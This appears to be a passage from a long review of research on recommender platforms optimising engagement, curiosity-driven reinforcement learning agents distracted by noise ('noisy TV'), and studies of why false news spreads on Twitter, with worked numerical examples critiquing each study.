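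When fans are rare enough, a platform gets the most clicks by always showing everyone two popular items, so it never learns who the fans are. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one item of each type. After every choice, the policy updates its estimate of how likely the user is to be a fan, and it returns to two popular items if the estimate falls below its starting value. With a discount factor of 0.99, this policy loses 0.12% of engagement and raises the value users get by 53%. A platform that cared only about the current visit would lose much more engagement (10.6%) for a smaller gain in value (29%).

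The size of the gain depends largely on the assumption that a niche item is worth (1 − p)/p to a fan, so the rarer the fans, the more intensely they care. At 1 in 100 a fan gains about 99, and at 1 in 1,000 about 999, so the average over all users is about 1 per visit in both cases. Two popular items are worth 1.86 per visit, counting the chance to pick the better one, and adding 1 increases that by just over half. If people with obscure tastes like their favourites only slightly more than everyone else likes the hits, most of the 53% gain disappears. Finding this in practice would be good evidence against the model. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes that the platform did not know in advance. Always showing popular items still gave users significantly less value in exchange for a very small gain in engagement.

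### When audiences and creators respond to the ranking

A ranking also changes what other people see and what creators make. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026), in *Ranking for engagement*, model a feed of news about an unknown quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each article gives an estimate, and the estimates scatter evenly around the truth. Users have their own estimates, which scatter in the same way, and they mostly click on articles from their own side. The platform ranks each article by

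popularity = clicks + η × shares

where η is the weight on a share, and people are more likely to click on whatever ranks higher.

The model's main assumption is that people with extreme views share more. In the simplest version of the formula, the chance that a user is the sharing type is 1 − exp(−z²/2), where z is how many standard deviations her estimate lies from the middle. The chance is 12% at half a standard deviation and 86% at two. Users of this type share only articles close to their own views, so extreme articles get the most shares.

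Suppose an accurate article gets 100 clicks and 5 shares, while an extreme one gets 60 clicks and 20 shares. A ranking based only on clicks scores them 100 and 60, but one that counts each share as 10 clicks scores them 150 and 260. The accurate article then ranks lower and loses clicks as a result. In a simulation by Germano and colleagues, raising the weight on shares (η) from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and what people read from 2.4 to 3.6. They call this distance misinformation, although nobody in the model makes anything up. Engagement also rose, because extreme users found more that they wanted to share.

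Reasonable evidence supports the assumption about sharing, at least for politics. Germano and colleagues cite data on more than 10 million American Facebook users in which shares of political and world news cluster at the two ideological extremes. Shares of sport and entertainment show no such pattern, so the mechanism should be weak there. The result would fail if moderates shared political news as readily as everyone else. It also depends on the truth lying near the middle of opinion. When one side is much nearer the truth, promoting its articles could improve accuracy, and the researchers acknowledge that large asymmetries may change their results.

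The paper's own test uses Facebook's 2018 decision to give more weight to shares and reactions. After the change, people in Italian and American surveys who got political information online, especially from Facebook, became more extreme and more hostile to the other side than people who didn't. Other differences between the groups could explain this result, and the comparison measures attitudes rather than accuracy. Randomised experiments on Facebook during the 2020 election found no such change in attitudes over three months.

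Creators also respond to rankings. Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier model creators who compete for engagement by investing in quality, using tricks such as clickbait, or both. Tricks raise engagement but annoy readers, who will not tolerate a post that leaves them worse off. In a simplified version, a post's value to the reader is its quality minus its trickery, and its ranking score is its quality plus its trickery. A creator who adds 2 points of trickery to a post that readers barely tolerate must add 2 points of quality to keep them, so the highest-quality posts can also be the most manipulative.

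Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier found this positive correlation in data from Twitter. A negative correlation among posts that compete for the same readers would have been evidence against their model. In the model, a policy that makes tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people read, because creators who use fewer tricks have less annoyance to make up for. A feed ranked by engagement can also leave users worse off than one that picks posts at random, because creators can put so much effort into tricks.

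### When people want the suspense

Some people are happy to wait for an answer. A football supporter could look up the result in a second but watches the recording for ninety minutes. In *Suspense and Surprise*, Jeffrey Ely, Alexander Frankel and Emir Kamenica model an audience that enjoys changes in its beliefs. Suspense depends on how much beliefs are about to change, and surprise on how much they have just changed. Hébert and Zhong note that information also arrives gradually in their model, but because the user has limited capacity to process it.

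Revealing the same information gradually can create more suspense. Suppose a match is even at the start and the audience knows the winner at the end. However the result is revealed, the expected squared changes in the audience's belief that a given side will win add up to 0.25. If the suspense before each change is measured as the square root of its expected squared size, revealing the result all at once gives a total of √0.25 = 0.5. Revealing it in four steps, each with an expected squared change of 0.0625, gives 4 × √0.0625 = 1, which is twice as much.

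A platform could reveal information equally slowly to the supporter, who enjoys the suspense, and the phone buyer, who wants the answer, and its logs might look the same for both. A button that reveals the answer immediately would distinguish them, because only the phone buyer would press it. If most people watching a slow reveal pressed the button, they could not have been staying because they enjoyed the suspense. If few did, the platform would be giving them what they came for.

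### Would better measurement help?

Better measurement would solve the problem in the model by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, where the platform already has the right goal and only misreads the evidence. It would also help in the clickbait model, provided the platform could measure quality in a way that creators can't fake. Ranking by quality would remove the reason to invest in tricks, and Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier show that it can even increase actual engagement. In the model by Besbes and colleagues, the platform can improve matters without measuring how much anyone values anything, by showing people unfamiliar items early on and watching whether they choose them again.

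Cunningham reports that platforms have run many experiments that ask users what they value, with mixed results. Users were often fairly positive about content the platform considered sensitive, such as nudity, bad language and partisan speech. Such content also tends to bring people back, whereas low-quality content drives them away. Using better surveys might therefore remove much of the low-quality content from a feed but leave the partisan material.

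The platform in Hébert and Zhong's model can hold the user at the point of indifference because it knows her in detail, so more data would tend to make her worse off. The platform in Germano and colleagues' model could bring readers closer to the truth by setting η near zero, without having to judge which articles are true, but it would lose engagement. Germano and colleagues suggest a tax on each share, which would make a high η less profitable.

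Competition between platforms may not make users better off, even if they can leave for one that treats them better. *Contestability and the Optimal Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which harmful content raises engagement and some users ignore the harm when choosing a platform. In this model, users are better off when everyone joins the established platform than when some join a new rival. The result depends on the users who ignore the harm, because a platform can't attract them by being less harmful.

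## Noisy-TV experiments with artificial agents and people

Schmidhuber identified the noisy-TV problem in 1991 and proposed to remedy it by rewarding an agent for improving its predictions. The problem remained mostly a thought experiment until curious agents became popular again in 2017, when Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced one that could learn from the images of a video game.

### A television in a maze

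Burda and colleagues had seen no sign of the noisy-TV problem in the games they tried, so they built a nine-room maze to produce it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it earned 1 point for reaching the goal. An agent without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, so it had no reward to learn from. With the bonus, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time.

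Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough. This is probably because the agents also earned a point for reaching the goal, which gave those that reached it a few times by chance a reason to leave the television. Agents rewarded only for curiosity would not have had that reason.

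Burda and colleagues point out that even when an environment isn't random, a poor learning algorithm or a partial view of it can make the next observation as unpredictable to the agent as randomness would.

### Noise in the background and noise on demand

A television that flickers whatever the agent does is easier to deal with than one the agent can switch. Pathak's agent had a filter that handles the flickering, and Oh, Kim and Kim (2024), in *A Temporally Correlated Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, set out how it works. An encoder φ turns each image s into a short list of numbers, called its features. An inverse model then looks at the features of two consecutive images and guesses which action a the agent took between them:

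guess of aₜ = g(φ(sₜ), φ(sₜ₊₁))

Engineers train the encoder and the inverse model together to guess correctly, so the encoder tends to keep whatever helps to identify the action. A separate forward model predicts the next features from the current ones and the action. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

r = ‖predicted φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

If the television flickers by itself, the picture gives no clue about whether the agent turned left or right. The encoder can therefore discard the picture, and the agent then gets no reward for watching it.

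If the agent has a remote control, a change of picture is good evidence that it pressed the button, so training favors an encoder that keeps information about the picture. The encoder processes one image at a time, so the inverse model can detect a change of channel only if different channels have different features. The forward model receives the button press as input but can't predict which channel will come next, so its error stays high and the agent earns a reward for every press.

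Turning around can have the same effect as a remote control. Blad and colleagues tested Pathak's method in mazes of two to six rooms in which the agent sees only a small area in front of it. When it turns, it sees things that weren't in the previous image, so the forward model can't predict them however long it trains. Turns are also among the easiest actions to identify from a pair of images, so the encoder keeps the details that show that the agent turned. The agent spent more time turning and less time moving forward, and the difference grew with the size of the maze. In the six-room maze, its advantage over an agent with no curiosity bonus almost disappeared.

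Mavor-Parker and colleagues found a trap of this kind in Bank Heist, an ordinary Atari game in which the player drives a getaway car through a maze, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. Each time the car leaves the maze and returns, the banks reappear in random places. An agent with Pathak's reward and no task reward kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither where the banks would appear nor when the dynamite would explode. Its score rose because a bank sometimes appeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. When the researchers corrected the reward for noise, the agent explored more but scored lower.

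Jarrett and colleagues later used the score in the same game to measure how well their own agent explored, and reported a large improvement. An agent stuck in the trap can also score highly, so the improvement is weak evidence of better exploration.

### Rewarding novelty or disagreement

One way to remove the randomness is to give the agent a prediction task with a fixed answer. In random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and others introduced later in 2018, engineers create a network f with random weights and never train it. They train a second network, f̂, to copy its output. The reward is the copying error on the new image:

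r = ‖f̂(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The network f always gives the same output for the same picture, so f̂ can learn that output even when the next picture is unpredictable. The error of f̂ is large for unfamiliar pictures and falls as the agent sees them again, so it measures novelty. A television with 30 still pictures stops being novel once the agent has seen each of them often enough.

Static is harder because frames rarely repeat. Even a screen of 10 by 10 black or white pixels can show 2¹⁰⁰ different frames, or about 10³⁰. The copying network may learn to handle static in general, but Jarrett and colleagues found that it struggles. They tested agents in a maze where moving blocks guarded four checkpoints, with no reward except curiosity. When the blocks moved at random, an agent using random network distillation still explored the whole maze. It did worse when a layer of random pixels covered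 a quarter of the frames, and much worse when it could make the pixels appear by doing nothing.

Another repair trains several models to predict the next state and rewards the agent where they disagree:

r = variance of f₁(s, a), f₂(s, a), …, fₙ(s, a)

Suppose three models predict that a pixel will have a brightness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The variance of these predictions is 0.06, and the agent receives this as a reward for looking. After training on enough static, all three models predict the average brightness, 0.5. Their predictions are still wrong for almost every frame, but they are identical, so the reward falls to zero. The drawback is that training several models takes more compute. Jarrett and colleagues add that in practice the models often converge on the same predictions too early, so the agent stops exploring things it has yet to learn.

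### Subtracting the noise, or explaining it afterwards

Mavor-Parker and colleagues keep the prediction error but subtract an estimate of the noise. Their network predicts the next image and also how far off it expects to be, as a variance σ² for each pixel. In the simplest setting, training minimises

error² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A larger σ² reduces the first term, so the network can excuse a large error by predicting a lot of noise. The second term makes that excuse costly. If the squared error stays at 9 however long the network trains, the cheapest value of σ² is also 9. The reward, averaged over the pixels, is

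r = error² − η × σ²

where η sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. Take again the two rooms with a squared error of 9, one with 9 points of noise and the other with 1. If the noise estimates are right and η is 1, the rooms earn 0 and 8, so the agent goes where it can learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2 in their tests on Super Mario and Space Invaders, which would make the rewards −9 and 7 and give the agent a reason to avoid noise altogether.

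In small grid mazes with noise that the agent could trigger, a curious agent without this correction visited far fewer places than it did without the noise. The corrected agent was almost unaffected. But the network also has to learn the noise estimate, and it can misclassify errors that more training would remove as noise. If it wrongly predicted a variance of 9 in the learnable room, the reward there would be zero and the agent would leave. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean subtraction isn't guaranteed, and that the estimates may get worse in unfamiliar territory, where a curious agent needs them most.

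Jarrett and colleagues don't estimate the noise. They use the example of a gambler who bets that a die will land on 6 and loses. He couldn't have predicted the loss, but he can work out afterwards that the die landed on a number from 1 to 5. That and the rules fully explain the loss, so he has nothing more to learn about the game. If he didn't know the rules, the loss would still puzzle him afterwards.

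In their method, a network looks at what happened and produces a summary z of whatever was unpredictable about it. Another network reconstructs the outcome x′ from the earlier state x, the action a and the summary z. For each step, the reward combines two terms, averaged over the possible outcomes:

r = (1/λ) × ‖x′ − reconstruction from x, a and z‖² + log[p(z | x, a) / p(z)]

The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is large if the outcome still doesn't make sense in hindsight. Without the second term, z could copy the whole outcome, so every reconstruction would be perfect and the agent would never be curious. The second term discourages this by penalising z if it depends on the state and action, because it then contains something the agent could have predicted. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward falls to zero everywhere the agent goes once the networks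 are as good as possible, provided the networks can represent the world correctly.

Oh and colleagues also give the model the outcome as input. Their encoder compresses the features of the new image into a probability distribution, a decoder reconstructs the features from that distribution and the action, and the agent's reward is the reconstruction error. They expect this method to reward noise less than forecasting would, because the decoder doesn't have to predict the outcome.

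In the maze with the four checkpoints, Jarrett and colleagues compared two agents that were identical except for the hindsight step. When doing nothing produced random pixels, the agent without hindsight kept doing nothing, while the hindsight agent explored as well as it had without any noise. They also tried Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rewards so rare that most agents score nothing, in a version that sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of the new one. The hindsight agent found most of the rooms, and the other agent made almost no progress on curiosity alone. These tests used three runs each. A broader test on ten difficult games used only one run per game, so its results are less reliable.

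### Learning progress with two networks

In September 2025, Hou and colleagues revisited Schmidhuber's remedy of rewarding improvement. Their agent has a dynamics model that predicts the next image and an error model that predicts the size of the error the dynamics model would have made before its latest update.

At each step, the dynamics model predicts the next image, and the agent calculates the logarithm of its mean squared error, ε. It stores ε in a queue of fixed length, along with the image and action that led to it. After every N steps, it updates both networks, training the error model on the queue, which holds errors from before the update. The reward is

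r = (error the error model expects) − ε

with both errors as logarithms. Until the queue is full, the reward is zero. Using logarithms means that halving an error always earns the same amount, so an agent can earn as much by perfecting a trivial detail as by correcting a serious misunderstanding.

In a test with handwritten digits, an image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. Hou and colleagues' reward fell to zero for both transitions after about 150 training steps. The noise-subtracting reward took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then the random digits could attract an agent.

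The agents then explored a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit, and the results were averaged over ten runs. One version of the maze had no noise, one had a wall that showed random pixels all the time, and one showed the agent a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. The learning-progress agent visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other agent. Without noise, an agent rewarded for reaching places far from those it had already visited in the same episode visited the most places, 1,276. Averaged over all three versions, the learning-progress agent visited 1,348 places, 7.6% more than the next best agent.

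That average implies that the learning-progress agent visited about 1,269 places in the maze without noise, about as many as the winner, and 13% more places with the noisy wall than without it. Nothing in the method explains why noise should help, so the 13% difference may be due to chance or to some other feature of the maze, and so may the smaller 7.6% lead.

Hou and colleagues added two "do nothing" actions to each Atari game and, in the noisy version, showed a random photograph whenever the agent chose one. Their learning-progress agent performed best in four of six games. With the noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent that had done best in Space Invaders without noise lost its entire score when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learning-progress agent began to score within 20 million steps, while the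 others needed at least 40 million.

In another experiment, each agent drove a simulated car in a valley and had an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. The results show how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent explored, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
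| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The inverse-dynamics agent's exploration collapsed, as we would expect with noise that it could trigger. Noise reduced the learning-progress agent's exploration the least, but without noise this agent explored considerably less than the ensemble. With noise, it led the ensemble by 6 points, but its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points between runs, so the lead could easily be chance. The noise-subtracting agent's results are harder to interpret because it explored only a third of the range even without noise, which suggests that its settings didn't suit this task.

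### What the learning-progress theorem proves

Hou and colleagues describe their reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain (IG), which would mean that a larger gain always earns a larger reward. Their theorem proves something weaker:

r ≥ IG / c

Here c is a positive constant. The other part of the theorem, that r is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, holds as long as models with different errors also differ in how well they explain the data. The inequality only sets a minimum reward for a given gain, so a smaller gain can still earn a larger reward.

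A small example shows that this can happen. Let c be 1, so that a model's likelihood is inversely proportional to its error, and use base-2 logarithms. In room A, the agent starts with two models it considers equally likely. The data then give one an error of 1 and the other an error of 1,024. In the theorem, the reward is the average log error under the agent's earlier beliefs, minus the log error of the better model, which here is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 − 0 = 5. The agent is now almost certain which model is right, an information gain of 0.99 bits.

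In room B, the agent gives one model a 10% chance and the other 90%. The less likely model turns out to have an error of 1 and the other an error of 16, so the reward is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The agent's confidence in the better model rises from 10% to 64%, an information gain of 1.24 bits. The agent therefore learns more in room B than in room A but receives a smaller reward, although both rooms meet all the theorem's conditions. The mismatch could be much larger if the worse model in room A had an even bigger error, because the reward would keep growing while the information gain could never exceed 1 bit.

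The theorem also describes a slightly different reward from the one the agent receives. The theorem's reward averages the earlier error over all the models the agent considered possible, but the algorithm's error model learns from the recorded errors of a single dynamics model. Hou and colleagues say that noise that doesn't follow a bell curve is difficult to analyse, and point to their experiments instead.

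Another argument given for the error model is that comparing the new model with a single older one can produce a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. But this can't happen if the new model is the one that best fits the data, which is the recommended choice. There may still be practical reasons to average, since errors vary from one image to the next. The zero condition is the useful part of the theorem for the noisy television, because it means an agent with nothing to learn from static gets no reward for watching it.

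### An agent with somewhere to go

An agent with a specific goal may need no novelty bonus at all. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an agent that receives only a description of the state it should reach. It learns a list of numbers ψ(s) for each state s, and training makes the lists more alike for states that tend to follow one another. It then behaves as if it were earning

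r = ψ(s) · ψ(goal)

which is high when a state's list resembles the goal's. At the start, almost every state looks like the goal. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, their lists become less like it, so the agent moves on to places it hasn't ruled out.

Bastankhah and colleagues compared this agent with one that combined random network distillation and a reward for reaching the goal. Both had to cross a maze of four rooms. In one corner room, an extra number in the agent's readings changed at random at every step, and the agents could not control it.

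Without the noise, the goal-driven agent succeeded 98% of the time and the novelty-driven agent 90%. With the noise, success fell by about 8% for the goal-driven agent and 11% for the novelty-driven agent. The agents differed much more in where they spent their time. The novelty-driven agent spent two to four times as long in the noisy room, even after it had discovered the goal. Part of this difference may not be due to the noise, since a novelty-driven agent would probably visit a side room more often anyway.

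In the noisy maze, the novelty-driven agent also visited 91% of the possible states, against 36% for the goal-driven agent, but this does not necessarily mean it explored more of the maze. The random number increased the number of states from 121 to 371, because each position in the noisy room counted as a different state for each reading. An agent could therefore raise its total by standing still there. In the maze without noise, the goal-driven agent visited slightly more states than the novelty-driven agent (90% against 82%).

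The success rates probably understate the effect of distraction, because an agent can waste a lot of time in a maze this small and still reach the goal. The comparison also leaves out noise that an agent can trigger, which caused the worst failures elsewhere. A goal helps only if someone can describe it in advance, and engineers often use curiosity because they can't describe one.

### Looking inside the model

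Blad and colleagues (2026) distrust changes in a model's error as a measure of progress, because the error can stay flat or rise while the model is still learning. They say the problem is more serious for learning agents than for models trained on a fixed dataset, because an agent's exploration determines what data it gets, and engineers judge it by its task reward rather than its predictions. A model may also learn things that never help with the task.

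They measure changes to the model's parameters instead, the adjustable numbers that determine its predictions. Each observation has a gradient, which shows how every parameter should move to reduce the error on that observation. The average of recent gradients, called momentum, shows which way the parameters have been moving. The reward is

r = (1/√d) × Σ |gᵢ × mᵢ / sᵢ|

where d is the number of parameters, gᵢ is the gradient for parameter i, mᵢ is the momentum, and sᵢ adjusts for differences in scale. If successive observations push a parameter by +1, +1, +1 and +1, the average is 1. Static might push it by +1, −1, +1 and −1, for an average of 0. Random pushes cancel out, so static earns little, but a pattern that keeps pushing the model the same way earns a lot.

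Blad and colleagues let agents choose among four groups of images, in which 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% of the labels' content was irreducible noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent most of its time on the noisiest group, and its average error over training was 23% higher than if it had chosen at random. The agent with the new reward divided its time almost equally among the groups, and its average error matched that of random choice. It did not prefer the images with noise-free labels, and chose them slightly less often once it had learned them.

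The benefit was clearer in the mazes where the agent kept turning. Replacing prediction error with the new reward, and changing nothing else, let the agent solve the six-room maze. Each result came from 50 runs.

Neither test shows that parameter changes are a better signal than changes in error. In the image test, a simple reward for changes in error also resisted the noise and ranked the groups in the same order, although its choices were less stable. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't include the situation their argument is about, in which error and learning diverge. They also accept that their reward doesn't distinguish useful learning from useless memorising, so an agent could earn it by memorising a telephone directory.

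### People facing randomness

Hou and colleagues took their idea from research on people. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Alexandr Ten, Pramod Kaushik, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Jacqueline Gottlieb gave nearly 400 people four guessing games about which foods imaginary monsters prefer. Three games had learnable rules of differing difficulty, and the fourth had random answers. After compulsory practice, players could choose which game to play. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible for a later test and gave the other no such goal.

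Ten and colleagues then compared several models of how people chose between games. The best-fitting models included both a player's accuracy and their learning progress, measured as the recent change in that accuracy. If a player gets 10 out of 20 right in two games, then 15 out of 20 in one and 10 out of 20 again in the other, learning progress gives her a reason to continue with the game in which she improved.

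Progress is an unreliable signal over short periods. Someone guessing at random between two answers will get 13 or more out of 20 right about 13% of the time, and could easily mistake this for progress. The finding comes from fitting models to people's choices, so it shows that people behave as if they track progress but doesn't establish that progress causes their choices.

Alireza Modirshanechi and colleagues found that randomness attracts people too. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), about 60 participants searched a network of images for ones that paid money, choosing an action at each image to move to the next. One region had no rewards, and participants could not predict which image would come next there, but they kept going back to it. A model driven by novelty explained their choices better than one driven by information gain. Participants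 explored the random region more when they had reason to hope for a bigger reward than the one they had already found. Some of the attraction may have been sensible, since they didn't know that the region had no rewards.

An earlier experiment by He Xu, Modirshanechi and others, *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), separated the effects of novelty and surprise, which often occur together. Only about a dozen people took part, searching for a rare reward in a world that sometimes changed without warning. Novelty best explained where they went before they first found the reward. Surprise mainly affected how quickly they learned, as we might expect if people take an unexpected event as a sign that their picture of the world is out of date.

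Choices alone can't show whether the brain separates noise from ignorance. Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose testing this by measuring the brain chemical acetylcholine in rodents as they navigate a virtual corridor. Responding in one zone would move the animal to a fixed place, and responding in another would move it to a random one. If acetylcholine tracks irreducible noise, it should stay high in the random zone even with experience. If it tracks ignorance, it should eventually fall in both zones.

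Both lines of human research indicate that people explore using simple signals, such as how well they are doing or how familiar something looks, and that their choices can be explained without assuming they calculate information gain. The results differ on how well those signals keep people from lingering on randomness, perhaps because of how the experiments were designed. Players of the guessing games learned after every guess whether they were right, so they could notice that they weren't improving. Participants in the network of images had no such feedback, and the random region contained so many images that it stayed unfamiliar for a long time. Researchers could test this explanation by asking people in the random region to predict each image and telling them how often they were right. If these people left sooner, a lack of feedback would be part of the reason the original participants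 stayed.

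## Observational studies of what spreads on social media

The laboratory studies of people facing randomness recorded what individuals chose to explore. On social media, people also choose what to share. If they prefer to share what is new, false stories may have an advantage, since anyone can make up something new. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral tested this idea on Twitter in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), and much of the later research is a response to their findings.

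They began with stories that six fact-checking organisations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, had judged true, false or mixed. They then collected replies that linked to one of these organisations, traced each reply to the tweet it answered, and gathered that tweet's retweets. An original tweet and its retweets form a cascade. The data cover 2006 to 2017 and contain about 126,000 cascades, in which some 3 million people tweeted more than 4.5 million times.

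True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Political falsehoods spread furthest. The accounts that spread false stories had fewer followers on average, so large audiences don't explain the difference. Removing automated accounts from the data left the main conclusions unchanged. Using a logistic regression that allowed for the original tweeter's followers, activity and account age, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that the odds of a retweet were 70% higher for a falsehood. If a true story had a 10% chance of a retweet, a comparable false one would have a chance of about 16%.

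The 126,000 cascades that Vosoughi and colleagues call "stories" came from 2,448 rumours, or about 50 cascades for each, according to a later analysis of the same data by Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors*. True rumours were more likely to have over 1,000 cascades, so larger cascades for false rumours don't necessarily mean that more people shared them. For example, if 2,000 people each post a true story and get five retweets, about 12,000 people have shared it. If 10 people post a false story and get 500 retweets each, only about 5,000 people have shared it.

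### How the study measured novelty

Vosoughi and colleagues used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and describes each tweet as a mixture of 200 of them. They picked about 5,000 users who had shared rumours and sampled about 25,000 tweets that these users had been exposed to in the 60 days before sharing. A rumour counted as novel if its mixture of topics was far from that of the earlier tweets.

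One of their three distances was the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With only three topics, suppose a user's recent feed was 50% sport, 40% politics and 10% health, and a rumour is 10% sport, 10% politics and 80% health. The divergence is

0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.4) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) = 1.97 bits

A rumour with the same topic mixture as the feed would score 0. The formula is the same as for Bayesian surprise, but here it compares topics rather than the user's beliefs. "The minister has resigned" and "The minister has not resigned" have almost the same topics, so they get almost the same score, although at most one is true and one may be much more surprising.

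False rumours scored higher on all three distances. People may have shared them for their novelty, but the difference could also come from how many accounts post about each event. When something important really happens, many accounts post about it independently, so a user's feed may be full of the subject by the time she retweets a report. Few other accounts cover an invented event, so its subject stays unfamiliar. False stories would then look more novel even if nobody cared about novelty. The comparison also includes only people who shared a rumour. To learn whether novelty made them share it, we would need to know how novel it was to people who saw it but didn't share it.

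Vosoughi and colleagues checked replies for signs that users noticed the novelty. Using a dictionary that links words to emotions, they found more surprise and disgust in replies to false rumours, and more sadness, anticipation, joy and trust in replies to true ones. But a person who replies "I can't believe this" may be expressing doubt, and may not have retweeted the story. The researchers acknowledge that they "cannot claim that novelty causes retweets".

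The reanalysis by Pröllochs and colleagues found that surprise and disgust were more common in the language around false rumours, but false rumours with more of this language did not spread further. Wider spread was associated with words of anger, anticipation and trust. Their model puts opposite emotions on a single scale, with surprise at one end and anticipation at the other, so they can't tell whether surprise reduced a rumour's spread or anticipation increased it. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that surprise drove the sharing.

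### Which stories people check

Fact-checkers have little reason to investigate routine news, such as a bridge reopening, so the true stories in the data are ones that somebody doubted, and they may spread differently from ordinary news. To address this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students judge a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered, and the results were nearly identical. This is good evidence that the organisations' choices didn't create the difference in how true and false stories spread. However, an automated rumour detector had selected the second sample, so it also consisted of claims that looked like rumours.

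A different way of choosing posts reversed the result. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2022), in *Diffusion of Community Fact-Checked Misinformation on Twitter*, studied 15,256 tweets that volunteers had checked in Birdwatch, the pilot version of Community Notes. They estimated that misleading tweets got about 37% fewer retweets than the others, after allowing for differences such as the author's number of followers. Volunteers tended to check posts by influential accounts, whereas professional fact-checkers tended to check rumours from less influential ones.

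In the Birdwatch comparison, volunteers labelled only 872 of the tweets, under 6%, as not misleading. These may have been unusually popular, because people probably don't bother to vouch for an accurate tweet unless it is already prominent or in dispute. An earlier Facebook study of about 4,000 rumours also found that true rumours got more shares on average. Vosoughi and colleagues reply in a note that this study was smaller and ended before the rise of false news after 2013. None of these samples represents everything people post, so the 70% figure applies to disputed claims on Twitter in those years, not to false claims in general.

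### Comparing cascades of equal size

Vosoughi and colleagues reported that falsehood spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly". Some of these differences may follow from size alone, since a cascade with 10,000 retweets will usually be deeper and broader than one with 100. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, therefore compared true and false cascades with the same number of users. Juul summarises the result in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, writing that false news gets bigger, but that true and false cascades of the same size do not differ significantly. The method can detect differences, because petitions, videos, pictures and news still had differently shaped cascades after the same matching.

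The simplest explanation is that false stories were more infectious, meaning that each share led on average to more further shares. A small difference in infectiousness can have a large effect. If each share leads to 0.8 more on average, the average cascade has 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 users. If it leads to 0.9, the average is 10. Juul and Ugander's result therefore doesn't change the finding that false stories spread more widely, but it removes a possible clue to the cause. In the standard contagion models they studied, anything that makes people more willing to share, whether novelty, anger or agreement, produces larger cascades of the same shapes.

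The depth figures are also less certain than the size figures. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) explains that Twitter attributes every retweet to the original poster, even if the user found the post through a friend's retweet. Researchers therefore have to infer the path, and larger cascades leave more room for error.

### Agreement and outrage as rival explanations

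Goebel, Susmann and colleagues (2024) tested novelty more directly in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*. They first looked at 223 tweets by politically neutral news outlets and found that the later a tweet came after the first one about the same event, the fewer retweets it got. This fits a preference for novelty, but it could also be because people want to join a current conversation or because Twitter's feed favours recent posts.

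Two further experiments involved 226 students and 301 online workers. Participants read evidence that, for example, risk-takers make good firefighters. They then read an update that supported or contradicted this evidence, using either new points or ones they had already read, and decided what to pass on to a newspaper editor. Participants found supporting information less surprising, but the odds of their passing it on were about 1.5 times as high as for contradicting information. Whether the points were new made no detectable difference.

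The experiments are stronger evidence about surprise than about novelty, because participants didn't rate the new points as any more novel than the old ones. The task may also have encouraged them to choose supporting information, since they were told to send what the editor would need to understand the conclusion drawn from the evidence. Still, the results show that people can be less willing to share information they find more surprising.

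Outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong, may also help explain what spreads. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) analysed more than a million links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets. In three comparisons on Twitter, the odds that responses contained outrage were 1.6 to 2.7 times as high for links to low-quality sources as for links to trustworthy ones. One comparison used links posted by the same users, which makes it less likely that the difference comes from angrier audiences. Posts that provoked outrage also got more shares, whichever kind of source they linked to.

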